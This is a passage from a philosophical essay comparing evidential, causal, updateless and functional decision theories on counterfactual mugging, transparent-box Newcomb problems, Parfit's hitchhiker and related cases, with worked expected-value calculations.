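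She might also think that she is helping another version of herself. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a coin toss that depends on a quantum event lands heads in some branches of reality and tails in others. A counterpart of hers would really receive the $10,000, so if she cared about her counterparts, she would have an ordinary reason to pay. Nesov rules this out in a postscript by stipulating that the coin lands the same way in almost every branch and that she doesn't care about the few exceptions.

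The $4,950 figure in the left-hand column also assumes that the agent gives no probability to predictors that reward refusal. Another reader invented such a predictor, "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose that at the first point the agent has probability *n* of meeting No-mega and 1 − *n* of meeting Omega. A policy of paying Omega is then worth 4,950(1 − *n*), and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000*n*, so paying is the better policy only if *n* is below about 0.33. This matters to anyone who wants to apply the first-point verdict to real life, but it doesn't affect the structure of the case, because we can specify which predictors there are.

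### If she might be Omega's simulation

The hardest possibility to exclude is that Omega makes its prediction by running a detailed simulation of the agent. If the coin lands heads, Omega has to find out what she would have done after tails, so the simulated person hears that the coin landed tails and that Omega wants $100. If the simulated person cannot tell that she is in a simulation, then the real agent, who hears the same thing, cannot be certain that she is real.

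Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, develop an idea that several earlier writers had suggested for Newcomb's problem. An agent in front of the boxes may be the real one or the predictor's simulation. If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is real, one-boxing costs her $1,000. When she thinks the two are equally likely, one-boxing comes out ahead by:

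$$0.5\times 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.5\times 1{,}000 = 499{,}500$$

So she one-boxes while reasoning causally throughout. All that has changed is what she believes about who she is.

Their paper deals with Newcomb-like problems in general, and the reasoning carries over to counterfactual mugging. Suppose that Omega runs one simulation after heads and none after tails. Anyone who hears "tails" is then either a simulated person after heads or the real person after tails. Let *c* be her credence that she is simulated, and assume that a simulated person cares about the money the real one will get. The causal advantage of paying is:

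$$U(\text{pay})-U(\text{refuse}) = 10{,}000\,c - 100\,(1-c)$$

This is positive when *c* exceeds about 0.0099, the same threshold that the evidential reasoner had for *h*. The thresholds match because *c* is also her credence that the coin really landed heads. With a fair coin, the agent hearing "tails" is equally likely to be simulated or real, so *c* is 0.5 and paying is worth $4,950. The simulation restores both her possible influence on the prediction and her uncertainty about how the coin landed.

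The same approach can be applied to an imperfect predictor. Cooper and colleagues model a 75% accurate predictor as one that simulates the agent half the time and otherwise guesses at random. They use a rule called Generalised Thirding, which makes the agent's credence that she is in a given position proportional to the number of agents she should expect to be in it. If Omega works like this, the expected number of simulated people who hear "tails" is 0.25, and the expected number of real ones is 0.5. Her credence that she is simulated is therefore 1/3, and paying is still better by about $3,267. For a predictor with accuracy *p*, that credence is (2*p* − 1)/(2*p*), which passes the threshold exactly when *p* exceeds 0.505, the same accuracy at which paying became the better policy at the first point.

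Cooper and colleagues prove a general result that explains the agreement. They allow the agent to randomize, so that a policy gives each act a probability, and they assume that whatever depends on her policy, such as a prediction, changes smoothly with those probabilities. As probability begins to shift toward a given act, the policy's expected value at the first point changes at some rate. CDT, combined with suitable beliefs about who she might be, permits the policy if and only if that rate is zero or negative for every act. The best policy always passes this test, since a positive rate would mean that some small shift improved it. In an appendix, they extend the result to agents who can make several different observations by applying the test to each observation separately.

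Other policies can pass the test too. In one of the paper's examples even the worst policy does, because the rate is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. Suppose Omega runs two simulations after heads and gives the agent $10,000 only if both of them pay. Consider someone who expects to refuse. If she is one of the simulations, she expects the other to refuse as well, so paying would not earn the $10,000. If she is real, paying costs her $100. Refusing is therefore consistent with her beliefs, even though a policy of paying is worth $4,950 at the first point. Paying is also consistent for someone who expects to pay. The possibility of being simulated can make paying rational for a causal reasoner, but how far it does so depends on what Omega does with the simulations.

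The smoothness assumption also matters. It would fail if Omega rewarded people who were certain to pay but not people who were 99.9% likely to. Cooper and colleagues construct a problem with a jump of this kind in which CDT never permits the best first-point policy, whatever the agent believes about who she is, as long as her beliefs meet two conditions. Roughly, she must take seriously the possibility of being any exact copy of herself that might exist, and she must give no credence to being in situations that could not arise.

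If the agent thinks she might be a simulation, the right-hand column of the grid can change from "refuse" to "pay" under both theories. An agent who pays for this reason is still judging from the second point, using the beliefs she has when Omega asks, but she is less sure about the coin than Nesov intended.

This possibility is harder to exclude than repetition was. A contributor to the *counterfactual mugging* thread suggests that Omega need not simulate anybody, since it might learn the agent's decision by checking which decision theory she follows. One could also stipulate that Omega is honest even with the people it simulates, so that it tells them the coin landed tails only when it did. But Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps regard herself as possibly being the prediction even if the predictor runs no simulation, because what she identifies with should depend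 only on how it behaves. If they are right, stipulating Omega's methods is not enough. The case has to stipulate that the agent is certain that the coin landed tails and that the $100 Omega wants is hers.

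## Whether other cases could do the same work

In counterfactual mugging, EDT and CDT each give different verdicts at the two decision points, but they agree with each other at both. A smaller change to Newcomb's problem, letting the agent see into both boxes, has the same effect.

### Transparent boxes

Gary Drescher published this version in 2006, according to Yudkowsky and Soares. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it forecasts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose it is right 99% of the time about what she would do on seeing them full. If the second box turns out to be empty, she may as well take the $1,000, so the policies worth comparing differ only in what she does when it is full:

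$$V_1(\text{one-box if full}) = 0.99\times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01\times 1{,}000 = 990{,}010$$

$$V_1(\text{two-box if full}) = 0.01\times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99\times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

A causal reasoner gets the same figures if her policy can influence the forecast. Once the agent looks and sees the million, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000 under either theory. This is because the forecast affects her payoff only through the contents of the box, which she can now see.

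| | Judged from the first point | Judged from the second point |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | One-box if full | Two-box |
| CDT | One-box if full | Two-box |

This is the same pattern as in counterfactual mugging. Before the forecast, either reasoner would pay up to $979,010 to bind herself to one-boxing. So we don't need counterfactual mugging to show that EDT's two verdicts conflict, or to show this in a case where the theories agree.

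Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people think two-boxing is rational here. Functional decision theory recommends one-boxing, because its follower still compares $990,010 for one-boxing with $11,000 for two-boxing after she has seen the million. When she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that the box holding the million would probably be empty. Schwarz calls this recommendation "insane".

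### Parfit's hitchhiker

An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a ride to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. Before the driver decides, the two policies are worth:

$$V_1(\text{pay}) = 0.99\times(-1{,}000) + 0.01\times(-1{,}000{,}000) = -10{,}990$$

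$$V_1(\text{refuse}) = 0.01\times 0 + 0.99\times(-1{,}000{,}000) = -990{,}000$$

Once she is in the city, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs nothing, so she refuses under either theory. Adding $1,001,000 to every outcome gives the payoffs from transparent boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares call the two choices "precisely equivalent". They ask why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Perhaps death in the desert is more vivid than an empty box, or cheating someone who saved your life feels wrong.

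That second explanation is a reason to prefer the boxes as a test. Someone who cares enough about keeping promises to give up $1,000 for this one pays the driver under both theories, without deferring to the first point. The driver's lie detection also complicates the case, because it picks up what the agent believes she will do. An agent who sincerely but wrongly expected to pay would get her ride and keep the money. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that their agents are smart enough to know what they will do on arrival.

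The hitchhiker case does have one advantage, which is that a driver who reads faces does not need to simulate anybody. In the case where the agent sees a full box, the predictor could find out what she would do by showing a full box to a simulation of her. An agent who sees the million then cannot be sure that she is the real one. If she cares about the real agent's winnings, a credence of about 0.1% in being the simulation is enough to make one-boxing better, even for a causal reasoner.

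### A glance that could be wrong

Seeing the contents reverses EDT's verdict, but how clearly does the agent have to see them? Suppose the second box is closed again and the predictor forecasts her act, as in the original problem. Before choosing, she glances through a dirty window in the box. What she sees looks either full or empty, and the glance is wrong with probability *ε*. Assume that, given the contents, its errors are independent of her act. If the box looks full, Bayes' theorem gives:

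$$\Pr(M\mid \text{one-box},\text{looks full})=\frac{0.99\,(1-\varepsilon)}{0.99\,(1-\varepsilon)+0.01\,\varepsilon}$$

$$\Pr(M\mid \text{two-box},\text{looks full})=\frac{0.01\,(1-\varepsilon)}{0.01\,(1-\varepsilon)+0.99\,\varepsilon}$$

As before, *M* is the proposition that the million is in the box. The acts then have these evidential values:

| How often the glance is wrong | One-box | Two-box |
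|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $999,898 | $501,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $999,990 | $910,836 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $999,999 | $991,196 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,011 |

If her glance is wrong once in 100 times, she is almost certain of the million if she takes one box, but only 50% confident of it if she takes both, because then either the predictor or her eyes must have made a mistake, and she trusts them equally. So she leaves the $1,000 behind even though the box looks full.

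EDT switches to two-boxing only when the glance is wrong less than about once in 98,900 times. Two-boxing is better if the chance of an empty box, given that she two-boxes, is below roughly 1 in 1,000, which means odds of about 999 to 1 that the box is full. The predictor's reliability makes the odds 99 to 1 that the box is empty if she two-boxes, so the evidence from the glance must favor a full box by about 99 × 999, or 98,900, to 1.

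By symmetry, the threshold is the same when the box looks empty. If her glance errs once in 100 times, she would still leave the $1,000 and take only the box that looks empty, because one-boxing would be worth $500,000 and two-boxing about $1,100. So whatever the error rate, she does the same thing whether the box looks full or empty. This fits the assumption that the errors are independent of her act.

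Counterfactual mugging doesn't require the agent to be as certain of what she observes as the transparent-box case does. After tails, an evidential reasoner declines to pay if her probability of heads is below about 0.0099. Since the coin is fair, she declines as long as reports of tails are wrong less than about once in 100 times. Improving Omega's accuracy barely affects this threshold, whereas a better predictor makes the transparent-box case harder to set up. If the predictor is right 99.9% of the time, EDT goes back to one-boxing once the agent's glance at the boxes is wrong more than about once in a million times, so the split with transparent boxes depends on her being almost infallible about what she sees.

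### When the predictor is never wrong

If the predictor is perfect, no fallible glance is good enough. An infallible glance causes a different problem. To evaluate two-boxing in front of a full box, EDT needs:

$$\Pr(M\mid \text{two-box},\text{sees full})=\frac{\Pr(M,\ \text{two-box},\ \text{sees full})}{\Pr(\text{two-box},\ \text{sees full})}$$

A perfect predictor never fills the box for someone who would take both boxes on seeing it full. An agent who sees a full box therefore has zero probability of being such a person, and can't condition on being one, because the conditional probability would have a denominator of zero.

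In Yudkowsky and Soares's statement of EDT, the agent does not consider acts that have probability zero. An agent who sees the full box then takes one box because it is the only act left to consider, not because she has found it better than two-boxing or deferred to the first point. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) avoids the problem by requiring the agent's model of the world to give every available act a positive probability, whatever the facts hidden from her. The predictor in the paper's examples must therefore have an error rate above zero.

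Taking both boxes after seeing the million is worth $1,001,000 at any accuracy short of 100%, so it also seems natural to take the limit and give it that value at 100%. Another suggestion is to allow for a slip that the predictor did not foresee, such as a cosmic ray striking the agent's brain and making her do the opposite of what she would have done.

But when EDT evaluates an act, it counts any evidence the act gives of a slip. In Yudkowsky and Soares's cosmic ray problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100, and she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up if a cosmic ray hits her. If she is nearly certain that she will take the $1, then taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her, so she takes the $1. With transparent boxes, a $1,000 check-up after a slip would exactly cancel the extra $1,000 from two-boxing.

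Counterfactual mugging has no such difficulty with a perfect predictor. Omega asks for the money whenever the coin lands tails, so people who would refuse hear the request as often as people who would pay. Refusing after tails therefore has positive probability as long as the agent gives herself some chance of refusing. Nesov can make Omega infallible, and EDT can still compare the two acts.

### Two sources of conflict

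The cases differ in how a policy gains or loses value. Let *π* be a policy, and let *π*(*E*) be the act it prescribes after observation *E*. The evidential value of the policy at the first point is:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{E}\Pr(E\mid\pi)\,V(\pi(E)\mid E,\pi)$$

The first factor is the probability of observing *E* given the policy. The second is the expected value of acting on the policy after observing *E*.

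Suppose the policy has no bearing on how likely each observation is, and that the value after each observation depends only on what the policy prescribes there. We can then maximize the sum by choosing the best act for each observation separately. EDT does exactly this at the second point, provided that the act tells her as much as the policy would. For a conflict between decision points, at least one of these conditions has to fail. In the table, the observation is a full box, arriving in the city or the coin landing tails:

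| | Probability of the observation | Value after it | Value otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes, one-box if full | 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Transparent boxes, two-box if full | 0.01 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Hitchhiker, pay | 0.99 | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Hitchhiker, refuse | 0.01 | $0 | −$1,000,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging, pay | 0.5 | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging, refuse | 0.5 | $0 | $0 |

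With transparent boxes and the hitchhiker, the better policy makes the agent more likely to see a good outcome. In counterfactual mugging, the coin lands tails half the time under either policy, and paying is the better policy because Omega rewards agents after heads if they would have paid after tails. Nesov writes in *Counterfactual Mugging* that whatever the agent does when Omega asks, "nothing else will happen differently in reality as a result".

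Once the agent has made the observation, only the middle column of figures still matters to her. In each case, the policy that was better beforehand has the lower figure in that column.

XOR blackmail is closer to transparent boxes, because the policy affects which houses get letters. Payers get one if the house is sound, and refusers get one if it has termites, so a policy of paying raises the chance of getting the letter from 1% to 99%. Refusing would be the better policy even without this difference in overall chance. If termites were 50% likely, payers and refusers would both get the letter half the time, and refusing would still be better by $500 on average. Omega's request, by contrast, depends only on the coin.

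### Evidential decision theory over several steps

Everitt and colleagues find one natural way to extend CDT, and two ways to extend EDT, to agents who act, observe something and then act again. Under action-evidential decision theory, the agent predicts her next observation using only her next act as evidence. Under policy-evidential decision theory, she also uses what she plans to do later. The second rule is close to the policy formula above.

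They show the difference with a parasite that makes people fond of cats. An agent has a 50% chance of carrying it and can pay a doctor to remove it, which lowers her utility by 4 units. If she doesn't, she may meet a kitten. Petting the kitten raises her utility by 1 unit, being ill lowers it by 10, and carriers are more likely to pet the kitten. An evidential reasoner would not pet the kitten under either rule.

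Before meeting any kitten, the policy-evidential agent treats this plan as evidence that she is healthy. She values skipping the doctor at about −3.5 and stays at home. The action-evidential agent does not yet count the plan as evidence. She values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so she pays to see him.

Everitt and colleagues also analyze a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the closed box before choosing. The predictor is 99% accurate about which boxes she takes, and the box is equally likely to be full or empty before she takes her own choice into account. Four of the policies have these values:

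| | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value |
|---|---|---|
| Look, then one-box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Look, then two-box | $501,000 | $11,000 |
| Don't look, one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Don't look, two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 |

Looking and then one-boxing ties for the highest policy-evidential value, but the agent would not go through with it, because once she had seen the contents she would want the extra $1,000. Everitt and colleagues consider only policies that the agent would follow at every step, so under both rules she does not look and takes one box. She would pay up to $489,000 to avoid looking under the action-evidential rule, and up to $979,000 under the policy-evidential rule.

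A policy of looking and then one-boxing only if the box is full is worth $500,500 under either rule. The same policy was worth $990,010 with Drescher's transparent boxes, because his predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, whereas this one forecasts what she actually does. If she takes one box when it is full and both when it is empty, this predictor's forecast comes true either way, so following the policy is no evidence that the box is full. A description of transparent boxes therefore has to specify what the predictor forecasts before anyone can calculate the first-point verdict.

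The meaning of conditioning on a policy is similarly ambiguous. Under Everitt and colleagues' formal definition, the agent supposes that she does what the policy prescribes in whatever circumstances actually arise. They ask whether she could then make rain less likely by planning to do something wildly improbable if it rains, and answer that she mostly could not, because she would not follow such a plan once it was raining.

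In counterfactual mugging, the definition leaves out what the agent would do after observations she never makes. After heads, she has nothing to do, so her behavior fits a policy of refusing just as well as a policy of paying. Supposing that she acts on a policy of paying would therefore give her no evidence, in the heads case, that Omega predicted payment. To get the $4,950 at the first point, we have to read the policy formula as conditioning on her whole policy, including what she would have done after tails.

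### A mugging on both sides of the coin

In counterfactual mugging, someone who pays after tails gets nothing back. According to the wiki entry *Counterfactual Mugging*, Chris Leong and the LessWrong user Cousin_it independently suggested a symmetric version, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. In this version, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

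| Policy | Outcome after heads | Outcome after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both sides | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay after heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay after tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both sides | $0 | $0 |

From the first point, paying on both sides is best, at $9,900. Each of the two mixed policies is worth $4,950 on average. The wiki entry contrasts an updateless agent, who always ends up with $9,900, with an agent who updates and always ends up with nothing. Some people take the case to show that one should consider what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way, and not only the branch one is in.

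But an agent who updates need not refuse. Suppose she has learned that the coin landed heads. Let *r* be her probability that she would have paid after tails, given that she pays now, and let *t* be the same probability given that she refuses now. With a perfect predictor, her evidential values are:

$$V_2(\text{pay}) = 10{,}000\,r-100$$

$$V_2(\text{refuse}) = 10{,}000\,t$$

She pays if *r* exceeds *t* by more than 0.01. An agent who thinks the way the coin lands doesn't affect her decision will have *r* close to 1 and *t* close to 0. Paying is then worth nearly $9,900 and refusing almost nothing.

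This is Newcomb's problem with smaller sums. The $100 takes the place of the transparent box, the $10,000 takes the place of the million, and what she would have done after tails determines whether she gets it. She does not have to care about what happens in the tails branch. If Omega pays her $10,000, it does so after heads, which is the result she knows occurred. A causal reasoner refuses because nothing she does after heads affects what Omega has predicted about tails. The grid is therefore the one for Newcomb's problem:

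| | Judged from the first point | Judged from the second point |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, choices correlated | Pay | Pay |
| CDT | Pay | Refuse |

Someone might pay because she defers to the first point or because she is an evidential reasoner with correlated choices, so the case does not separate the two conflicts.

If *r* and *t* were equal, EDT would refuse at the second point, so its verdicts at the two points would differ after all. One could try to weaken the correlation by having Omega ask for $200 after tails and $100 after heads, so that the agent no longer faces the same question in both cases. That is unlikely to remove the correlation entirely, and a gap of 0.02 between *r* and *t* would still be enough to make her pay after tails. Ordinary counterfactual mugging needs no stipulation about this correlation, because no correlation could bring the agent money after tails.

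*The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces the requested payment to $1. It argues against "decision-theoretic consequentialism", by which it means no longer caring about possible worlds in which an observation went differently. At least in the earlier version, an evidential reasoner can stop caring about those worlds and still pay.

### Two types of updatelessness

Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* also distinguishes problems by whether the agent gets the reward herself. Demski argues that in some problems, called "all-upside", deciding from an earlier point of view makes the agent better off in the very situation she is in. The example is "Agent Simulates Predictor", a Newcomb problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor will forecast. Counterfactual mugging is "mixed-upside" because the benefits go to other possible selves,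 whom the agent no longer believes in by the time she decides. The wiki entry places Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker outside the mixed-upside group.

One reader objected that the gains go to other possible selves in both types of case. This seems right for transparent boxes, where an agent who sees the million loses $1,000 by leaving the other box, just as the person Omega asks loses $100 by paying. The reader thought the difference was that, with an accurate predictor, someone who would take both boxes never sees the million, whereas the person Omega asks would be asked whatever she did.

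Another contributor agreed and restated the distinction in terms of gambles. In an all-upside case, the better policy replaces some possible outcomes with definitely better ones, while in a mixed-upside case, it accepts a loss in one possible world for a gain in another.

On this second definition, transparent boxes are all-upside only if the predictor is perfect. The one-boxing policy then brings $1,000,000 for certain instead of $1,000, but EDT can no longer evaluate two-boxing in front of the full box. With a 99% accurate predictor, the policy is still a gamble, though at excellent odds. Compared with two-boxing, it gains the agent $999,000 if the predictor reads her correctly but costs her $1,000,000 if it does not, because she finds an empty box where a two-boxer would have found a full one. Counterfactual mugging remains a gamble however accurate Omega is, because it depends on a coin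 toss.

Demski thinks one can build a decision theory that handles the all-upside cases without paying in the mixed-upside ones, and gives a proposal called asymptotic decision theory as an example. Demski thinks it unlikely that any natural theory would pay in the mixed-upside cases but fail the all-upside ones. If that is right, we learn more about an agent from seeing her pay Omega than from seeing her one-box with transparent boxes. An agent who leaves the $1,000 beside a full box may follow the first point only when doing so reliably makes people like her rich, whereas one who pays Omega follows it even when she is certain to lose by it. This is the best reason to keep counterfactual mugging alongside the simpler cases.

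Another reader thought the distinction was beside the point. An agent offered the chance to become someone who would pay Omega tomorrow would maximize ordinary expected utility by accepting. An agent whose theory rules out paying would therefore have reason to replace that theory, and the reader saw no point in studying theories that an artificial agent would soon abandon. But this argument applies only to agents who get the offer before the toss, and the person in Nesov's case does not.

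The reply in the discussion was that full updatelessness may be unattainable when the uncertainty is about mathematics. Suppose Omega's offer depends on whether some large number is prime instead of on a coin flip. The agent's starting probabilities should leave out the answer, but it is unclear what else they should leave out. She may be nearly sure of the answer if she uses every test for primes she knows, but if she sets aside those tests and other mathematics as well, she may not understand what Omega is offering.

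A contributor tried to make this precise with an agent that can find only short proofs, a predictor that can find longer ones, and a question whose answer takes an even longer proof. The agent pays, but only because it cannot work out what would happen if it refused. An agent too weak to answer the question also cannot prove that the question is hard, so as far as it knows, the predictor might be able to find the answer too.

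Demski's practical suggestion is "policy selection", in which the agent thinks for a limited time, picks a policy using the probabilities she has reached, and then follows it. Demski calls this a messy compromise because nothing determines how long she should think. She may stop too soon and choose a policy based on poor probabilities, or think for so long that she learns what she was supposed to ignore before choosing.

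How Omega chose its statement also matters. Suppose Omega would have paid out only if the second prime number were 4. An agent who knows it is 3 has little reason to pay for a reward that depends on a falsehood. But if Omega picked the statement by a process equally likely to produce true and false statements, paying could be part of a policy that does well on average.

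## Which decision point should govern the choice

Under both EDT and CDT, it is rational to refuse when Omega asks for the $100, though before the toss it would have been rational to adopt a policy of paying. The formulas don't determine whether the agent should refuse or pay, because she can apply them either to acts, using her present probabilities, or to policies, using her earlier ones.

### A theory that would replace itself

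An agent who learns today that Omega will play its game tomorrow would pay to commit herself to handing over the money if the coin lands tails. If she could change how she makes decisions, she would do that instead. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this a dynamic inconsistency in both EDT and CDT, and adds that it gives an artificial agent an incentive to modify itself, which is risky.

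Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Commitments require foresight and can cost money, and an agent who acts as she would have committed to act needs neither. They also expect the correct theory to endorse its own use. CDT instead advises an agent to stop using it in future problems but keep using it in those already under way. Burgess and Joyce accept this and hold that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time.

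An evidential reasoner who rewrote herself would make a smaller exception, only for coins whose results she already knew. If Omega had already made its prediction and tossed the coin, but she had not heard the result, she would still want to become someone who pays.

Brian Skyrms asked in 1982 when a decision rule would recommend itself to someone choosing among rules. Meacham sets aside agents who expect to forget things, to change what they want or to break the rule, since the rule is not at fault in those cases. Even for the remaining agents, EDT does not always recommend itself. An evidential reasoner expects to do better than EDT by following some rule that leaves the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, or one that pays in counterfactual mugging if she is choosing before Omega's coin toss.

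EDT can also lose money when nobody rewards a disposition, so the reply that these predictors simply reward people for being irrational would not explain all of its losses. In a case from Frank Arntzenius that Meacham describes, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it.

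An evidential reasoner bets on the Red Sox if she hears that she will win, because winning that bet pays $2 instead of $1. She also bets on the Red Sox if she hears that she will lose, because she then loses $1 instead of $2. She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and loses $7 on average over the series. A causal reasoner ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and gains $7 on average. The evidential reasoner would also have chosen to bet on the Yankees throughout if she had decided before the predictor spoke.

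### Building the first point into the theory

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* introduced what people now call updateless decision theory. It describes an artificial agent that knows its own program and has to choose an output for the input it has received. The agent treats the world as a larger program that runs the agent's program as a part of it. It works out what the larger program would do for each possible output, and chooses the output with the best average result.

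Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program that runs once for each side of the coin. The agent starts each run with $100. In one run, Omega asks the agent for its money. In the other, Omega computes what the agent would do if asked, and pays it $10,000 if it would give the $100. With a perfect predictor, an agent that gives ends with nothing in the first run and $10,100 in the second, or $5,050 on average. An agent that refuses ends with $100 in both. The agent hands over the money because it never sets the probability of the other run to zero.

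An updateless agent still uses what it observes. In Dai's second example, balls are drawn from an urn holding five red and five white ones, and the agent must give the probability that each ball will be red. Its best answers are 1/2 for the first ball and, if that one was red, 4/9 for the second, the same as those of an agent that updates. The two kinds of agent differ only when the result in one situation depends on what the agent would have done in another.

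Dai's original agent chooses an output for the one input it has received. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a version that chooses a complete mapping *f* from inputs to outputs before it looks at any input:

$$EU(f)=\sum_{E}M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

Here *E* ranges over the ways the world could go, *M*(*f*, *E*) is the weight given to *E* if the agent implements *f*, and *U*(*E*) is how good *E* is. The agent finds the best mapping and returns the output that mapping assigns to the actual input. Choosing a whole mapping helps when an agent must coordinate with copies of itself. Suppose one copy wakes up in a red room and another in a blue room, and they win a prize only if they choose different doors. A copy that considers only its own output has no reason to prefer either door, but a mapping can send the red-room copy left and the blue-room copy right. Counterfactual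 mugging calls for only one decision, so agents following either version pay.

Meacham's cohesive decision theory applies the same idea to a person's whole life. Its formula is:

$$CoEU(CS)=\sum_{i} ic(w_i : CS)\,iu(w_i)$$

*CS* is a comprehensive strategy, which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. *ic*(*w* : *CS*) is her initial probability for the possible world *w* on the supposition that she follows the strategy, and *iu*(*w*) is the initial utility of that world. She then performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to her present problem. Unlike McClennen's resolute choice, the theory doesn't require her to have made a plan earlier or to have the willpower to stick to one.

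Under functional decision theory, an agent asks what would happen if her decision procedure had a different output, with no reference to an earlier time. She lets everything that depends on that output change with it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and her predictor to two calculators working out the same sum. If one gave a different answer, the other would too, though neither affects the other. An observation only determines which output she is choosing, namely the one for an agent who has observed that, and does not change the probabilities she uses. In counterfactual mugging, she chooses the output for "tails, and Omega wants $100". Omega's prediction after heads depends on the same output, so she pays.

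### Evidential decision theory for policies

Meacham's formula leaves open how to suppose that the agent follows a strategy. If she uses ordinary conditional probabilities, the result is EDT applied to policies. When Omega asks for the money, she evaluates her policies without first updating on the request, so she still gives heads a 50% chance, and she pays. She is still an evidentialist because she weighs outcomes by their probability given her choice.

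If she supposes causally instead, she gets a cohesive version of CDT. The theories still disagree with each other after they have all moved to the first point:

| | EDT for policies | Cohesive CDT | Functional decision theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Smoking lesion | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke |
| Newcomb's problem, forecast made before her birth | One-box | Two-box | One-box |

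The third row leaves out the tickle defence. In the last row, functional decision theory one-boxes only if the predictor worked out how she would decide. If the predictor instead looked for a gene that happens to be common among one-boxers, the gene is like the lesion, and she takes both boxes.

An evidentialist persuaded by the case for the first decision point therefore doesn't have to become a causal or functional decision theorist. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of their theory, in which the agent conditions on her decision procedure producing a certain output. They don't adopt it because nobody has defined probabilities conditional on a mathematical falsehood, such as the claim that the procedure produces an output it doesn't.

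### What the agent knows after tails

Chris Leong, who leans towards paying, thinks paying is harder to justify than most people suppose. The person Omega asks knows that the coin landed tails. She accepts that refusing would have cost her $10,000 after heads, but replies that this is irrelevant because heads did not happen. She never disputed the calculation, so repeating it does not answer her objection.

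Pointing out that she would have committed herself does not help either, because she had not heard of the game and made no commitment. In Newcomb's problem, someone who acts as though she had committed to one-boxing will probably still find the million, but in counterfactual mugging, after the coin lands tails, she keeps her $100 by acting as though she had made no commitment.

A traveler who comes home safely does not send an insurer the premium for a policy she would have been wise to buy. A defender of the decision point before the toss will reply that the insurer would not have covered her, whereas Omega would have paid an agent disposed to pay if the coin had landed the other way. That explains why the disposition was valuable before the toss, but the agent is now deciding whether to give up $100.

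Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* makes a similar point about transparent boxes. It holds that taking both is rational, even though one-boxers usually end up richer. On this view, a disposition can be profitable even if some of the acts it leads to are irrational.

Choosing from the first point can also lose an agent much more than $100. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret and cost the agent $1,000,000 unless the agent sends $1,000. The blackmailer starts the program only after predicting that the agent will pay. Once it is running, EDT and CDT both recommend paying. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, while a payer always loses $1,000. The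 theory recommends paying only if the error rate is above 0.1%. At 0.09%, an agent who is blackmailed by mistake still refuses and loses $1,000,000, knowing that sending $1,000 would have prevented the loss.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that such recommendations would seem less absurd if people stopped presenting them as decision theory. It attributes them to a separate consideration, something like cooperating with one's past self. This may well explain why some people want to pay. But if the agent values this cooperation enough to give up $100 for it, paying is her best act at the second decision point. Also, in Nesov's case, her past self never asked her for anything.

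### Blaming the lack of a commitment

A defender of the second point can accept that the agent would have profited from a commitment but deny that this counts against EDT or CDT. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne took this position in 2004 about a different case. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, all within two minutes. Each piece's value to her equals its fraction of the apple, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, which is worth −10.

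Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking this one makes her slightly better off. So she takes every piece and ends up at −9. If she could bind herself, she would take some large finite number of pieces and stop. Arntzenius and his colleagues conclude that the theory is not at fault, and that rational agents who cannot bind themselves can be exploited in some situations.

The general claim, which Meacham calls the Binding Principle, is that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He rejects it because giving Eve the power to bind herself adds options and so changes the decision problem. A theory's success in the new problem doesn't excuse its failure in the original. He compares the principle to excusing a theory because the agent would have done fine with a coin to toss. Knowing everything would also help an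 agent, but nobody excuses a theory's bad advice to agents who don't know everything.

He accepts a weaker excuse, that we should not hold a result against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. This excuse does not help EDT in counterfactual mugging, because a cohesive agent pays without having bound herself. Those who think it is correct to refuse after tails will not think EDT needs an excuse.

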